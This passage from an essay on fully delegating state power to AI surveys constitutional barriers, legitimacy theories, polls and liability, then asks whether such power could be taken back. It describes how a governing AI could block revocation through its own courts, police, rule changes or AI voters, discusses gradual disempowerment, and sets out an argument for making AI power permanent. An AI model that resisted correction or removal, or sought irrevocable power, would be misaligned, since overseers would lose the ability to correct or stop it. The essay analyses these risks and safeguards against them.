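The intelligible-principle test also applies only to rule-making. The Constitution gives judicial power to courts whose judges "hold their offices during good behaviour". In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the agency that regulates financial markets could not fine people for fraud in its own tribunal, because they had a right to a jury. The Constitution also requires members of the House of Representatives to be at least 25 years old and to face election every two years. Full delegation would therefore require a constitutional amendment,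 which normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and approval by 38 of the 50 states.

### Can a company's AI receive public power?

Legal scholar Volokh's *The Myth of the Federal Private Nondelegation Doctrine* separates three objections to a delegation. Congress may have no right to give the power, the recipient may have no right to exercise it, or the way the recipient would use it may be a problem. The second objection could apply to an AI even if Congress wrote a perfect mandate, especially if a private company owned and ran the AI.

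The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) summarises the usual rule that the federal government may not give a private actor governmental authority without supervising it. Volokh doubts that a single private nondelegation doctrine exists. But in 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later it upheld a revised scheme in which producers only proposed prices and an agency could approve, reject or change them.

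The FCC case raised this issue too, because a private non-profit company calculates the figures used to set the phone charge. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamps them. Kagan replied that the question was whether the figures could take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

That answer could allow AI a large role. A department might approve 10,000 AI-drafted regulations a year without changing any and argue that it had kept the final say. Solum's trustee, who signed whatever her program prepared, would pass the same test. Other rules, such as the duty to consider public comments, would still be obstacles. The company in the FCC case also did mostly accounting and could not make policy, so a court might rule differently on an AI that chose policies.

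A dispute over horse racing may show how much supervision is necessary. A private authority writes rules for the sport, investigates suspected violations and imposes penalties, so it performs something like all three functions in a narrow field. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) oversees it. The Congressional Research Service reports that one appeals court thought the FTC could supervise the authority adequately, for example by requiring it to ask permission before taking enforcement action. Another ruled against the arrangement, and both sides have asked the Supreme Court to intervene.

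The government could avoid the private-company problem by building its own AI. But anyone who exercises significant federal authority must be an officer. Officers are appointed by the president, a court or the head of a department, and they swear an oath to support the Constitution. The rules on appointment and oaths assume that an officer is a person.

### Germany reserves judging to judges

Article 92 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, entrusts judicial power to judges. In 1967 the Federal Constitutional Court relied on it to strike down rules that let tax offices impose criminal fines. People could challenge these fines in court, but the Constitutional Court held that only a judge could impose a criminal punishment in the first place. Under that ruling, a German SAITA could not send a defendant to prison, even if the defendant had a right of appeal.

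Article 92 of Germany's Basic Law does not state that a judge must be human. An ordinary statute requires judges to be German citizens with legal training, but parliament could change it. The stronger obstacle is Article 20, under which the people exercise state authority through elections and through separate legislative, executive and judicial bodies. Article 79 forbids any amendment that affects the principles of Article 20. Merging all three powers in one AI would therefore seem unlawful even if every member of parliament voted for it. Article 146 allows the German people to adopt a new constitution, but doing so would replace the existing legal order.

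Germany is also stricter than the United States about delegated rule-making. Under Article 80, a statute may authorise only the federal government, a federal minister or a state government to issue regulations, and the statute must set out their content, purpose and scope. A minister could use AI to draft a regulation but would have to issue it herself.

The United Kingdom has the fewest formal barriers because it has no single written constitution and its courts do not normally strike down Acts of Parliament. In principle, Parliament could pass an Act giving its powers to an AI. But some senior judges suggested in a 2005 case that they might refuse to apply an Act that abolished the courts' ability to review the government.

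### European rules in December 2026

European Union law restricts automated decisions without banning them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. But a member state can authorise such decisions by law if that law protects people's rights and interests. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to reword the article kept this exception.

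The article can apply even when a human formally makes the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a German agency that produced credit scores for banks was itself making an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on the score. This is close to the opposite of Kagan's approach, because the court looked at how much the software influenced the decision rather than at who gave the final approval.

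The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it helps judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case. Developers of such systems must meet standards including accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. The Act's introductory text, which guides interpretation but is not binding by itself, says that AI may support judges but that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity".

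These standards are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR limits on solely automated decisions | In force since May 2018 |
| AI Act bans, including one on predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone | Mostly in force since February 2025 |
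| AI Act standards for new high-risk systems in courts, policing and welfare | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| The same standards for public authorities' systems that were already in use | Authorities and developers have until 2 August 2030 to comply |

A court that installs an AI assistant in early 2027 may have more than three years before the AI Act's standards apply to the assistant, unless the assistant's design changes significantly. The court would still have to respect the right to a fair hearing before an independent tribunal under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. That right is probably a bigger obstacle to an AI court than anything in the AI Act.

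### Solum's three kinds of legitimacy

A lawful grant of power could still be illegitimate, because a parliament might follow every procedure and have no moral right to approve the grant. Solum divides this problem into three parts and answers each by comparing AI with the regulatory agencies that people already accept.

**Democratic legitimacy** requires democratic institutions to authorise the law. Solum argues that an AI that wrote its own rules could still meet this requirement. Unelected officials already write many rules because a legislature has told them to, and if an Act of Congress is enough to make an independent agency legitimate, he sees no reason why it should not do the same for an AI.

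**Transparency** requires the public to have access to the law. Solum accepts that an AI applying rules hidden inside its network would be enforcing secret laws, so its rules would have to be public. He is less worried that people might not be able to follow how the AI arrived at them. Legislators make deals in private and agencies keep many of their discussions to themselves, so an AI that gave even an approximate account of its reasoning might be no less transparent.

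**Constitutional role legitimacy** requires officials to act only within the role that the constitution gives them. In the United States, this makes the nondelegation doctrine relevant here too. Solum answers that Congress could give the AI an intelligible principle to follow, as it does with agencies.

This comparison is a useful corrective to the habit of measuring AI against an ideal government. But agencies get part of their legitimacy from what other people can do to them after the original grant:

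| What people can do | To a regulatory agency | To an AI that does one agency's work | To a fully delegated state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question it | Legislators can summon its head | Legislators can summon the officials in charge of it | No separate legislature exists to ask |
| Sue it | A court can overturn its decisions | A court can do the same if it can assess the AI's reasons | The AI hears the case |
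| Dismiss it | A president or minister can replace its leaders, within legal limits | The government can replace the system | Nobody can, unless the constitution has kept that power for humans |
| Defund it | The legislature can cut its budget | The legislature can stop paying for it | The AI sets the budget |

Solum's reply therefore works for a system like SAITA, the kind he was writing about, but not for full delegation, because under full delegation the AI would have replaced the institutions that make agencies acceptable.

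The EU officials he mentions are also under closer control than his essay suggests. The AI Act lets the Commission adjust some of the Act's rules for five years at a time, and this power renews automatically if nobody objects. Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can revoke the power at any time or block an individual change within three months. If the EU's AI Office fines a company under the Act, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. An advocate who wanted to treat an AI like the Commission would have to accept all of these controls.

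### Danaher on participation and comprehension

Danaher argued in 2016 that public decisions need more than good results to be legitimate. People must also be able to take part in making them and to understand the reasons for them. Algorithms too complex to follow would make both harder, even if they produced good decisions.

He modelled the argument on the philosopher David Estlund's discussion of epistocracy, or rule by the people who know most. The case for epistocracy runs roughly as follows:

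1. Some political decisions are better than others, whatever procedure produced them.
2. Some people are better than the rest at recognising those decisions.
3. Those people should therefore have authority over the rest.

Estlund accepted the first two steps for the sake of argument but rejected the third, asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know that a patient should stop smoking, but that does not entitle her to lock up his cigarettes. Danaher saw that Estlund's question would still apply if an algorithm replaced the expert.

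Danaher considered two responses and thought neither was likely to work. People could resist by keeping algorithms out of public decisions, but they would lose real benefits. Alternatively, they could accommodate algorithms by having humans review the results or by improving people's ability to understand them. He doubted either would keep up with the technology.

Most people do not understand their present governments either, but some people understand existing law. Few voters have read a tax code, yet an accountant can explain a tax rule to her client, a journalist can find out who asked for it, and an opposition party can promise to repeal it. Danaher's concern is strongest when no human can do any of these things.

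Since 2016, language models have weakened the argument that citizens could not understand an AI government's decisions. Such a government could answer every citizen's questions in plain language at any hour, which no parliament has done. However, its explanation of a decision might not match the actual cause, and citizens who could not check the explanation would have to trust it. The argument about participation has hardly changed, because a citizen could understand a decision perfectly and still have had no part in it.

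### Kolt on laws that people could not follow

Kolt's *Superintelligence and Law* describes several ways AI lawmaking could damage the rule of law. An AI might change rules too quickly for people to know what they are, or give reasons that only another AI could follow. It might also demand precautions that no human could take. If it adapted its rules to each situation in real time, they would no longer be general or public, and Kolt would not call them law.

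Even if an AI legislature published its rules, as Solum recommends, it could change them faster than people could read them. Suppose it amended one page of law every minute, or 1,440 pages a day. A lawyer who spent two minutes on each page could read 240 in eight hours. She could use another AI to find the pages that affected her client, but she would then depend on that AI to know what the law required. The legislature could avoid this by limiting how often it changed the rules, but it would lose some of the fast revision that makes AI lawmaking attractive.

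Kolt also points to a conflict of interest. Laws apply to AI systems as well as people, so an AI that writes law can write rules for itself. It might, for example, relax cryptocurrency regulation because this would make it easier for AI systems to trade online. Human legislators have the same conflict when they set their own pay, but voters can punish them for it. A mild version of this conflict has already occurred. Anthropic's "constitution" for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, credits several Claude models as contributors, and they wrote first drafts of some passages.

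Strict enforcement could also make bad laws harder to change. Police forces miss most minor offences, and Kolt thinks an AI could come close to catching them all. That would be welcome for burglary, but people have often got rid of bad laws by breaking them openly or in order to challenge them in court. If the AI punished every violation at once, it could stop a protest before anyone heard about it. A fully delegated system would have less need for protests if it noticed unjust laws by itself, but it would be worse at noticing them if nobody dared to disobey.

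### Abiri's public constitution

One way to give people a say in an AI's values is to have them write those values. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, starts from Anthropic's method, in which a model learns to follow a written set of principles. Abiri thinks this makes the system's general aims easier to discuss but leaves two deficits. The first, the opacity deficit, is that people still cannot see why the AI made a particular decision. The second, the political community deficit, is that the AI lacks roots in any society whose members share a history and argue about how to live together. A private company cannot fix this second deficit by choosing principles on everyone's behalf.

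Abiri would have the public draft the constitution through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. Developers would have to train every leading AI model in the country on it, public or private, or would have strong incentives to do so. Public bodies called AI courts would apply the constitution's principles to concrete cases, and developers would use the rulings to train later models. If the constitution required respect for privacy, for example, an AI court might rule on whether a welfare system could read a claimant's bank statements.

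A small experiment suggests that members of the public could draft rules for such a system. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. The resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half and put more weight on objectivity and impartiality. The participants would probably have disagreed more about taxes or abortion than they did about rules for a chatbot.

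Abiri presents his plan as a thought experiment and assumes that the training works as developers claim. The plan would help most with democratic legitimacy. It would help less with individual decisions, because a benefit claimant who can read the AI's constitution may still not know why the AI rejected her claim. The plan also relies on AI courts that can tell developers when a model has misunderstood a principle. If the AI ran these courts as well, it would decide what its own constitution meant, and the public could not enforce the constitution it had written.

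The public's authorship of an AI constitution would also weaken over time. If voters approved one in 2030, everyone who had been old enough to vote then would be at least 68 by 2080, so most adults would be living under principles they had never had a chance to approve. People inherit ordinary constitutions in the same way, but they can elect a legislature that proposes changes.

### What people tell pollsters

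Abiri distinguishes between whether people believe an authority is legitimate and whether it meets the standards that would justify its power. Polls can measure only the belief, and their results depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

In 2019, IE University in Spain surveyed about 2,500 Europeans, and 25% favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. Support was highest in the Netherlands, at 45%, according to Tagiew. He also notes that the Dutch protested the same year against SyRI, a government system meant to predict welfare fraud. A court stopped SyRI in 2020. People who like the idea of AI in government may still object when it is used to investigate them or their neighbours.

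In 2021 the university asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of national legislators and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. This time 51% of Europeans were in favour. Support was 66% in Spain, but 69% of people in Britain were against. The result does not show that support for AI government doubled in two years, because the question also offered a cut in the number of politicians, and the AI would have shared the parliament with those who remained.

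Outside Europe, 75% of Chinese respondents supported the idea and 60% of Americans opposed it. Nizov similarly writes that people in authoritarian countries are more accepting of algorithmic government. This may be because they have less political influence to lose, though some may be reluctant to criticise an official policy of promoting AI.

In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults what role AI should play in various activities. About 70% would accept at least a small role for it in searching for fraud in benefit claims, but most wanted it to have no role in deciding how to govern the country. These answers fit the distinction between decision support and delegated authority fairly well, although Pew did not ask who would make the final decision about a suspected fraud.

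None of these questions described a system that would make the laws, enforce them and judge disputes. Even a large majority for such a system would be weak evidence of consent if people had not understood that they might be unable to reverse the decision later.

### Who would answer for a wrongful decision?

If the AI in a fully delegated state wrongly stopped a man's disability benefit and he lost his flat as a result, he could turn only to the system that had made the mistake. In most democracies, he could appeal to a tribunal, ask a court for compensation and complain to his representative, who could question the minister. Victims of Australia's Robodebt scheme got their money back because people outside the welfare department could examine what it had done.

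No one could hold a governing AI responsible in any ordinary sense. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal theorist Scott Veitch (2025) points out that AI systems are not legal persons and that the threat of punishment neither motivates nor deters them. A legislature could make an AI a legal person, as it has done with companies. Kolt lists penalties such as confiscating an AI's assets, restricting its activities or modifying it, but doubts anyone knows whether they would work. These penalties would make little sense for an AI government, because its assets would be public money, so confiscating them would penalise taxpayers, and the AI would have to order its own punishment.

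The man would have a better chance of success against the company that built the AI. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product-liability rules that treat software as a product. These cover injury, damaged property and lost data, so he might be able to claim for his illness but not for the missing benefit. A manufacturer also has a defence if the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements, which the AI itself would have written in a fully delegated state.

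That leaves the state that chose to use the AI as the party to hold responsible. A Canadian tribunal similarly held a private company responsible in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

This case counts against Veitch's broader claim that autonomous AI is moving beyond the reach of law. The passenger could sue the airline that had put the chatbot on its website, so the chatbot did not need to be a legal person. He won because a tribunal independent of the airline heard his claim.

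Existing rules on suing the state fit an AI government badly. Under Article 34 of Germany's Basic Law, the state is liable when someone in public office breaches a duty to another person. If no official took part in an AI's decision, it is unclear whose breach would count. A legislature could fix that by making the state liable for its software's mistakes.

Immunity is harder to deal with. In the United States, people generally cannot sue legislators for the laws they pass or judges for their rulings, while most other officials have less protection. This is tolerable partly because a court can strike down a bad law and a higher court can reverse a bad judgment. An AI with all three powers could describe almost any decision as legislative or judicial to claim the strongest protection, and no other branch could correct its mistakes.

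The state could set up a fund to compensate victims without requiring them to prove fault. New Zealand has run a scheme like this for accidental injuries since 1974. A fund might get the man his money faster than a lawsuit would, but somebody would have to decide whether the AI had made a mistake. If the AI decided, it could reject his claim for the same reason that it stopped his benefit. If a human panel decided and the AI had to pay, the panel would hold a small part of the judicial power.

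## Whether delegated power can be taken back

A constitution could give parliament or another human body the legal right to withdraw a governing AI's powers. In practice, that body could remove the AI only if people were able to make the system stop and run the state without it.

*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, a 2026 post about what might happen once AIs make a society's most important decisions, uses AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's distinction between decision handoffs and trust handoffs. In a decision handoff, AIs make decisions on their own. In a trust handoff, they could also seriously harm people, who rely on them not to. Robodebt was only a decision handoff, because ministers could have ended it at any time. Full delegation could begin as a decision handoff and become a trust handoff over the years without any change in the law.

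### Four ways to lose the ability

Officials can lose the skills they would need to resume the work. Suppose a welfare office stops recruiting caseworkers when the AI takes over, and 10% of its remaining caseworkers leave each year. It will have 59% of them after five years and 35% after ten, and none of those left will have decided a claim since the AI took over. Supervising the AI may not keep them in practice. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of automation weakens the critical thinking that overseers need. Their position paper draws on research in several fields, so it gives good reason to expect a loss of skill, but it does not show how quickly this would happen in a ministry.

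Services can also come to depend on the system, even if officials keep their skills. An AI might recalculate every family's benefits each night from the previous day's earnings, while human officials could do so only once a month. Families that had learned to budget by the day would run short of money for weeks after a return to human government. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) describes a milder version of this dependence in companies where AI ranks the options and a person approves one. Such companies become efficient in familiar conditions but fragile when conditions change.

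Enforcement is a third problem, because a fully delegated state might have few officials left who could refuse an order. The AI would direct the police, pay the technicians at its data centres and control who could enter them. Even an AI that was not hostile could block a revocation. If its court ruled that the revocation vote had broken a procedural rule, its police would carry on as before, and parliament would have no other police to send.

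Because the AI makes the law, it could change the rules on revocation. The constitution could bar the AI from changing those rules, as Germany's Basic Law bars changes to its most important principles, but Germany has a separate court to enforce that ban. If the AI is also the court, a right to revoke its powers "in case of serious failure" would offer little protection, because the AI would decide which failures are serious.

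The AI could even block revocation by changing who votes rather than the rules. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, suggests in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) that political rights for AIs are one promising way to hand over power, and expects AIs to make nearly all decisions eventually because there could be so many of them. If a country had 50 million human voters and 200 million AI voters, and every human voted for revocation while every AI voted against it, revocation would get only 20% of the vote.

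### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a reason why a careful government might not try to prevent all of this. They call the process gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden seizure of power by AI.

One argument is that a government has a practical reason to keep its citizens reasonably content, because it depends on them to work, pay taxes, fight and staff its offices. If AI did the work, and the companies that ran it paid the taxes, that reason would weaken. The government could also use AI to influence what people read and believe, making it harder for them to organise against it. People with less income would have less political influence, which would make their income harder to protect.

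Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live largely on oil or other resources and depend less on taxing their people. They think the process could happen even if every AI did what its owner intended, and they know of no concrete, plausible plan to stop it. One of them, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, thinks people would become "meddlesome parasites" in an economy run by machines, according to Wilbin's summary of a podcast interview. Duvenaud's personal estimate is a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100.

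The argument is about a society with many AIs and many owners. Under full delegation, no human government would remain to respond to incentives, so people's treatment would depend directly on the AI's goals. An AI that wanted to serve people would do so without needing their taxes. But if its goals were wrong, people would have very little to bargain with, because a general strike would hardly disrupt a state that did not use their labour.

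### Objections to the argument

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. In these scenarios, society slides towards disaster and nobody seriously resists, which is not how people have usually responded to disruptive technology. People's expectations alone can change events. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, people who expected AI to take over might strike, riot or elect a government that banned it long before it could rule them.

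This is a strong objection to the idea of a smooth decline, but it is less reassuring about whether power can be taken back, because strikes work best while employers and governments still need workers. If Jedlička is right, the conflict is likely to come before or during the handover, and people who lost it might not get a second chance. A government frightened by riots might also automate its police sooner than planned.

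Other critics expect AI to concentrate power among fewer people rather than take it from everyone. Shareholders would still own the AI companies and politicians would still command the state's systems, so somebody could step in if the results were obviously terrible. But an owner who stops alone may lose business to the others. Mowshowitz quotes Teslo's remark that some people building AI in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they feel they cannot stop on their own. And if a few owners kept the power to switch the system off, ordinary citizens would still have little ability to stop it, either directly or by making the owners act.

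A more hopeful reply is that well-behaved AIs would warn people in time. In the online discussion *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors answered that even fully aligned personal AIs might not solve collective action problems, but was unsure. For example, AIs might correctly advise two rival countries that they would be safer if both kept human officials in charge, but each might still automate for fear that the other would do so first.

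The comparison with oil states is also inconclusive. Norway has earned a great deal from oil since the 1970s and has remained a democracy. It had strong institutions before it found the oil, which suggests that such institutions can survive when a government's incentives change. But Norway has always taxed its people and needed their work, so it doesn't show what happens when a government needs neither, which is the situation that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

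### Would an AI hand power back?

People might not need to take the power back if the AI returned it. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* calls this "handback" and gives four reasons why it could happen:

- The AIs conclude that the handoff was a mistake by human standards, for example because too few people had agreed to it.
- They finish a limited job, such as dealing with a rogue AI.
- They could go further only by becoming more capable or working in unfamiliar conditions, and cannot make themselves trustworthy there.
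- They discover that they are misaligned but are honest enough to step down.

According to the post, trustworthy AIs would keep to minimal goals, such as preventing coups, and to conservative means, such as staying near human intelligence. Such an AI would have a natural stopping point, but a system with a permanent duty to govern everything would not, so the second reason applies poorly to full delegation.

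Stepping down because of misalignment is the least likely of the four, because an AI with generally wrong values would still need the right values about giving up power. Relying on an AI to hand back power also gives people no protection if it is wrong and sure of itself, which is when they would most want that power back.

Still, the post says the return of power to people is likely enough that they should keep their own decision-making institutions. A commenter agrees that this is necessary but doubts that it is enough, because an institution can survive on paper after its members have forgotten how to do the work. In the post, people mostly advise the AIs and comment on their proposals. The commenter points out that judging someone else's plan gives people no practice in making a plan, choosing under pressure or carrying a plan out. The loss of skill could go unnoticed for years, because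 reviewers can sound competent long after they can no longer do the work. Keeping people in training would also seem more wasteful the better the AI governed.

### Five safeguards

Constitution writers could try to keep revocation practical in several ways. The table shows which of the four losses each would address.

| | Lost skills | Dependence on the system | Control of enforcement | Power to amend the rules |
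|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Periodic votes | No | No | No | Partly |
| Unconditional human veto | No | No | Only if the body has its own means of enforcement | Yes, if it covers changes to the revocation rules |
| Parallel human institutions | Yes | Partly | Only if they include police | No |
| Limits on the field | Partly | Partly | Yes, if police and data centres stay in human hands | Yes, if the constitution does too |

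**An expiry date** ends the AI's authority unless people renew it, so opponents do not have to win a vote to remove the AI. It also gives every agency a reason to plan for the day the system stops. However, agencies would have to keep those plans up to date, and a company might not sign a 30-year railway contract with a government whose authority could lapse in four years. An expiry date offers little protection when nobody is free to refuse renewal. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, was due to lapse after four years. By 1937 his party was the only one left in parliament, and it renewed the Act.

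Periodic votes on whether to keep the AI would be cheap to hold and would make people discuss the question. They would also give an AI that wanted to stay in office a reason to postpone painful reforms until after the vote, a habit that advocates of AI government dislike in politicians. The bigger difficulty is that there might not be enough trained people left to take over the AI's work. If the welfare office had only a third of its caseworkers left, voters who disliked the AI might sensibly vote to keep it.

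A human body with an unconditional veto could block any decision, including a change to the revocation rules, without giving a reason. The main drawback is delay, because people review rules far more slowly than an AI can write them. To reduce the delay, the body could let most changes take effect immediately and cancel them later if necessary, and require prior approval only for those that would be hard to undo.

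Bentham's Bulldog opposes even a veto that causes no delay, and argues that letting people overrule a much wiser AI should not improve its decisions, just as giving a beginner a veto over the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves would not improve his play. But this comparison has the same weakness as the one with self-driving cars. Carlsen and the beginner agree that the aim is to win, whereas citizens may disagree with the AI about the aim, and a veto lets them act on that disagreement.

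A veto also does little to help anyone take over governing from the AI. It stops one decision, but the AI still proposes the next, and the members who hold the veto get no more practice at governing than other reviewers do.

**Parallel human institutions** would have people do some of the real work from start to finish. Suppose a welfare office decides a million claims a year, and each claim costs £1 if AI decides it and £100 if an official does. If officials decided 2% of the claims, the total would be about £3 million, compared with £1 million for AI alone and £100 million for officials alone. At 500 claims each, this would keep 40 officials practised in the work. Replacing the AI completely would take 2,000. If each trained official could train four more a year, the office would reach that number during the third year. An office with no trained officials would have nobody to train the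 first recruits.

Sending claims to officials might also harm the claimants. If officials got 5% of decisions wrong and the AI 1%, the 20,000 human decisions would include 800 more errors than the AI would have made. The office could catch some of these errors by having the AI check each decision after the official had made it and before it took effect. Officials would still get practice at the whole job, and fewer claimants would be harmed by their mistakes.

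Besides practising on easy cases, officials would occasionally need to run the office for a week without the system, ideally at a busy time of year. These drills would be slow and unpopular, but they would show which services could no longer cope without it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations using AI agents adopt procedures to counteract the loss of skill, and treat overseers' needs as being as important as the agents' capabilities.

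**Limits on scope** would keep some subjects out of the AI's control. The most useful subjects to withhold, if the delegation is to be revocable, are the police, elections, the constitution and physical control of the data centres. Government would be somewhat slower where AI and human responsibilities met. For example, a new traffic rule written by the AI would have to wait for human police to enforce it. This may be the safeguard most likely to work, precisely because it gives up the original proposal's aim of full delegation.

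Bentham's Bulldog offers a much larger version, in which people keep the resources near Earth and AIs govern distant space. That would leave people in charge of most of what they care about. But if the AIs controlled nearly everything else, people would keep the resources near Earth only as long as the AIs chose to let them.

Funding one safeguard while neglecting the others could achieve very little. A state with well-trained officials could not make the AI leave if it had no police of its own. Even with police and a veto, it would need trained officials to govern afterwards.

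### The argument for permanence

Every safeguard that lets good people withdraw the AI's power could also help bad people do it. A general who wanted to rule the country might use the veto to paralyse the government, or take over the body that held the switch. An AI could not reliably prevent coups if anyone with the right password could shut it down. People who trust the AI more than any future government therefore have a reason to make its power permanent. Alexander's God design, in which the AI chooses its own direction and humanity's, seems to leave people no way to revoke that power.

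Bentham's Bulldog adds that human control can be irreversible too. People have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods, and the author is not sure that power held by humans, which might later pass to AI, is less risky than the reverse. A human veto would also tend to block the moral reforms that people most need but least want. The author's example is the welfare of wild animals, which most people ignore but an AI might take seriously.

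Permanent delegation could be safer than revocable delegation, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the AI is dangerous from the start, and that people with a working power to revoke would stop it in half of those cases. The power to revoke then has a 2.5% chance of preventing a disaster. If a violent faction has a 0.1% chance each year of seizing that power, the chance that it will have done so passes 2.5% after 26 years and reaches almost 10% after a century. On these figures, a state expected to last for generations would be safer without a power to revoke.

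The result depends on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that the AI never gets worse. If a sound system had a 0.2% chance each year of going wrong, and people caught half of those failures, revocability would prevent about as many disasters each year as it caused, and the state would keep the benefit from the early years. The second is that a faction capturing the switch would do as much damage as a dangerous AI that nobody can stop. Human dictatorships have ended, often when the dictator died. A dictator who could redirect the AI might last much longer, so the constitution should let people switch the system off but not let the same people rewrite its goals. A faction that used the switch would then face separate human institutions, if the state had kept them working.

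Even Bentham's Bulldog does not want an early handoff to be permanent and proposes a legal process, similar to a constitutional convention, for humans to retake control. The author would also require strong evidence of alignment and a record of good decisions on smaller matters before any handoff.

Making the AI's goals permanent would protect the state only from later factions. The people who first wrote those goals might also be a faction, and nobody could ever remove what they had written.
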